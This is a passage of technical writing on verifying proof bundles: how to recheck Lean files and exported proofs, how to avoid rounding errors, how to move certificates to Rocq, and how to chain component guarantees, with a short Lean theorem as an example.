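|---|---|---|
| A number, or a log with the word "verified" | The sender's word | Ask for the problem and the certificate |
| The problem and the certificate | Enough to rebuild the proof | Run a checker with a soundness theorem |
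| Lean source files | A proof, plus code that runs during compilation | Compile in isolation, then export the proof and recheck it |
| Compiled Lean files | Theorems that the kernel may never have seen | Pass every theorem through a kernel again |
| An exported proof | A proof with no runnable code | Compare the statement and run several checkers |

Compiled files need rechecking because, as Carneiro explains, code running inside Lean can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. Rechecking the file with the official kernel is enough to catch this. An exported proof is the safest of these forms, but export alone doesn't protect against every kernel bug. According to the Lean Language Reference, some of the bugs fixed in 2026 survive export, and comparator needs a second checker to catch them.

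Numbers can also change when a program writes them to a file. Suppose a bundle proves that a margin is at least 2/3, and the program writes the bound as 0.6667. That is slightly more than 2/3, so the proof doesn't cover the claim in the file. Programs should write such numbers as exact fractions, or round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

Moving a bundle to another proof assistant is harder, because Rocq, for example, can't read Lean's proofs. One option is to state the Lean theorem as an axiom in Rocq. This is quick, but the guarantee also depends on Lean's kernel and on a correct translation of the statement. Translations can go wrong in small ways. For example, Lean defines $2 - 3$ as 0 for natural numbers, while a tool that works with integers gets −1.

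The other option is to move only the certificate and recheck it with a Rocq program that has its own soundness theorem. Checking a list of Farkas multipliers takes little more than multiplication and addition, so the certificate is often easier to move than its proof. The recipient still has to state the problem correctly in Rocq.

### Combining bundles

Systems usually have several components, and their guarantees combine only if the ranges fit. Suppose a sensor unit $f$ takes inputs from 0 to 1, and one bundle proves that its output always lies in $[0, 0.5]$. A second bundle proves that a controller $g$ is safe, meaning that its output is at most 1, for every input in $[0, 0.6]$. Every number in $[0, 0.5]$ is also in $[0, 0.6]$, so the two proofs chain:

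```lean
theorem chain (f g : Rat → Rat)
    (hf : ∀ x, 0 ≤ x → x ≤ 1 → 0 ≤ f x ∧ f x ≤ 1/2)
    (hg : ∀ z, 0 ≤ z → z ≤ 3/5 → g z ≤ 1) :
    ∀ x, 0 ≤ x → x ≤ 1 → g (f x) ≤ 1 := by
  intro x h0 h1
  have h := hf x h0 h1
  exact hg (f x) h.1 (le_trans h.2 (by norm_num))
```

Here `hf` and `hg` are the two guarantees. The last line applies the controller's guarantee to the sensor's output, and `norm_num` (an arithmetic tool from Mathlib) proves the one missing fact, $1/2 \le 3/5$.

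Now suppose the second bundle covers only $[0, 0.4]$. The missing fact becomes $1/2 \le 2/5$, which is false, so the theorem doesn't compile. This doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The sensor's true maximum might be 0.38, with 0.5 merely the best bound that the verifier found, or the controller might be safe up to 0.7 although nobody has proved it. An engineer can try several remedies:

- prove a tighter bound on $f$, for example by splitting its input range;
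- prove separately that $g$ is safe on $[0.4, 0.5]$;
- allow only those inputs for which $f$ provably stays below 0.4;
- test the value while the system runs, and switch to a simple backup controller when it exceeds 0.4.

The last remedy works even if nobody can improve either proof, but the backup needs a safety proof too.

Rounding between the components can also break the chain. Suppose $f$'s theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the real sensor's output can be off by 0.001. The output then lies between −0.001 and 0.501. The controller's guarantee holds only on $[0, 0.6]$, so it doesn't cover an output of −0.0005. Whoever writes the controller's specification should leave some room at both ends, for example by proving safety on $[-0.01, 0.6]$.

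For a proof to cover every step of a feedback loop, where a component's output becomes its own next input, the proven output range must lie within the input range. If a bundle proves that inputs in $[0, 0.6]$ give outputs in $[0, 0.5]$, a value that starts in the input range stays there forever, since every output is a permitted input. If the bundle covers only inputs in $[0, 0.4]$, an output of 0.45 is possible after one step, and the proof doesn't cover the next step.

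The combined theorem depends on every axiom and assumption used in either part. If one bundle relies on compiled evaluation, so does the combined theorem. The assumptions may also conflict. If the sensor's theorem assumes a temperature above 20 degrees and the controller's assumes one below 10, the combined theorem is valid but never applies.

The more statistical guarantees a result depends on, the less confident a recipient can be that all of them hold. If two bounds each hold with 99% confidence, both hold with at least 98% confidence, because the chance that either fails is at most 2%. For ten such bounds, the figure is at least 90%. An engineer who needs 99% confidence for a system of ten components should therefore require 99.9% for each.
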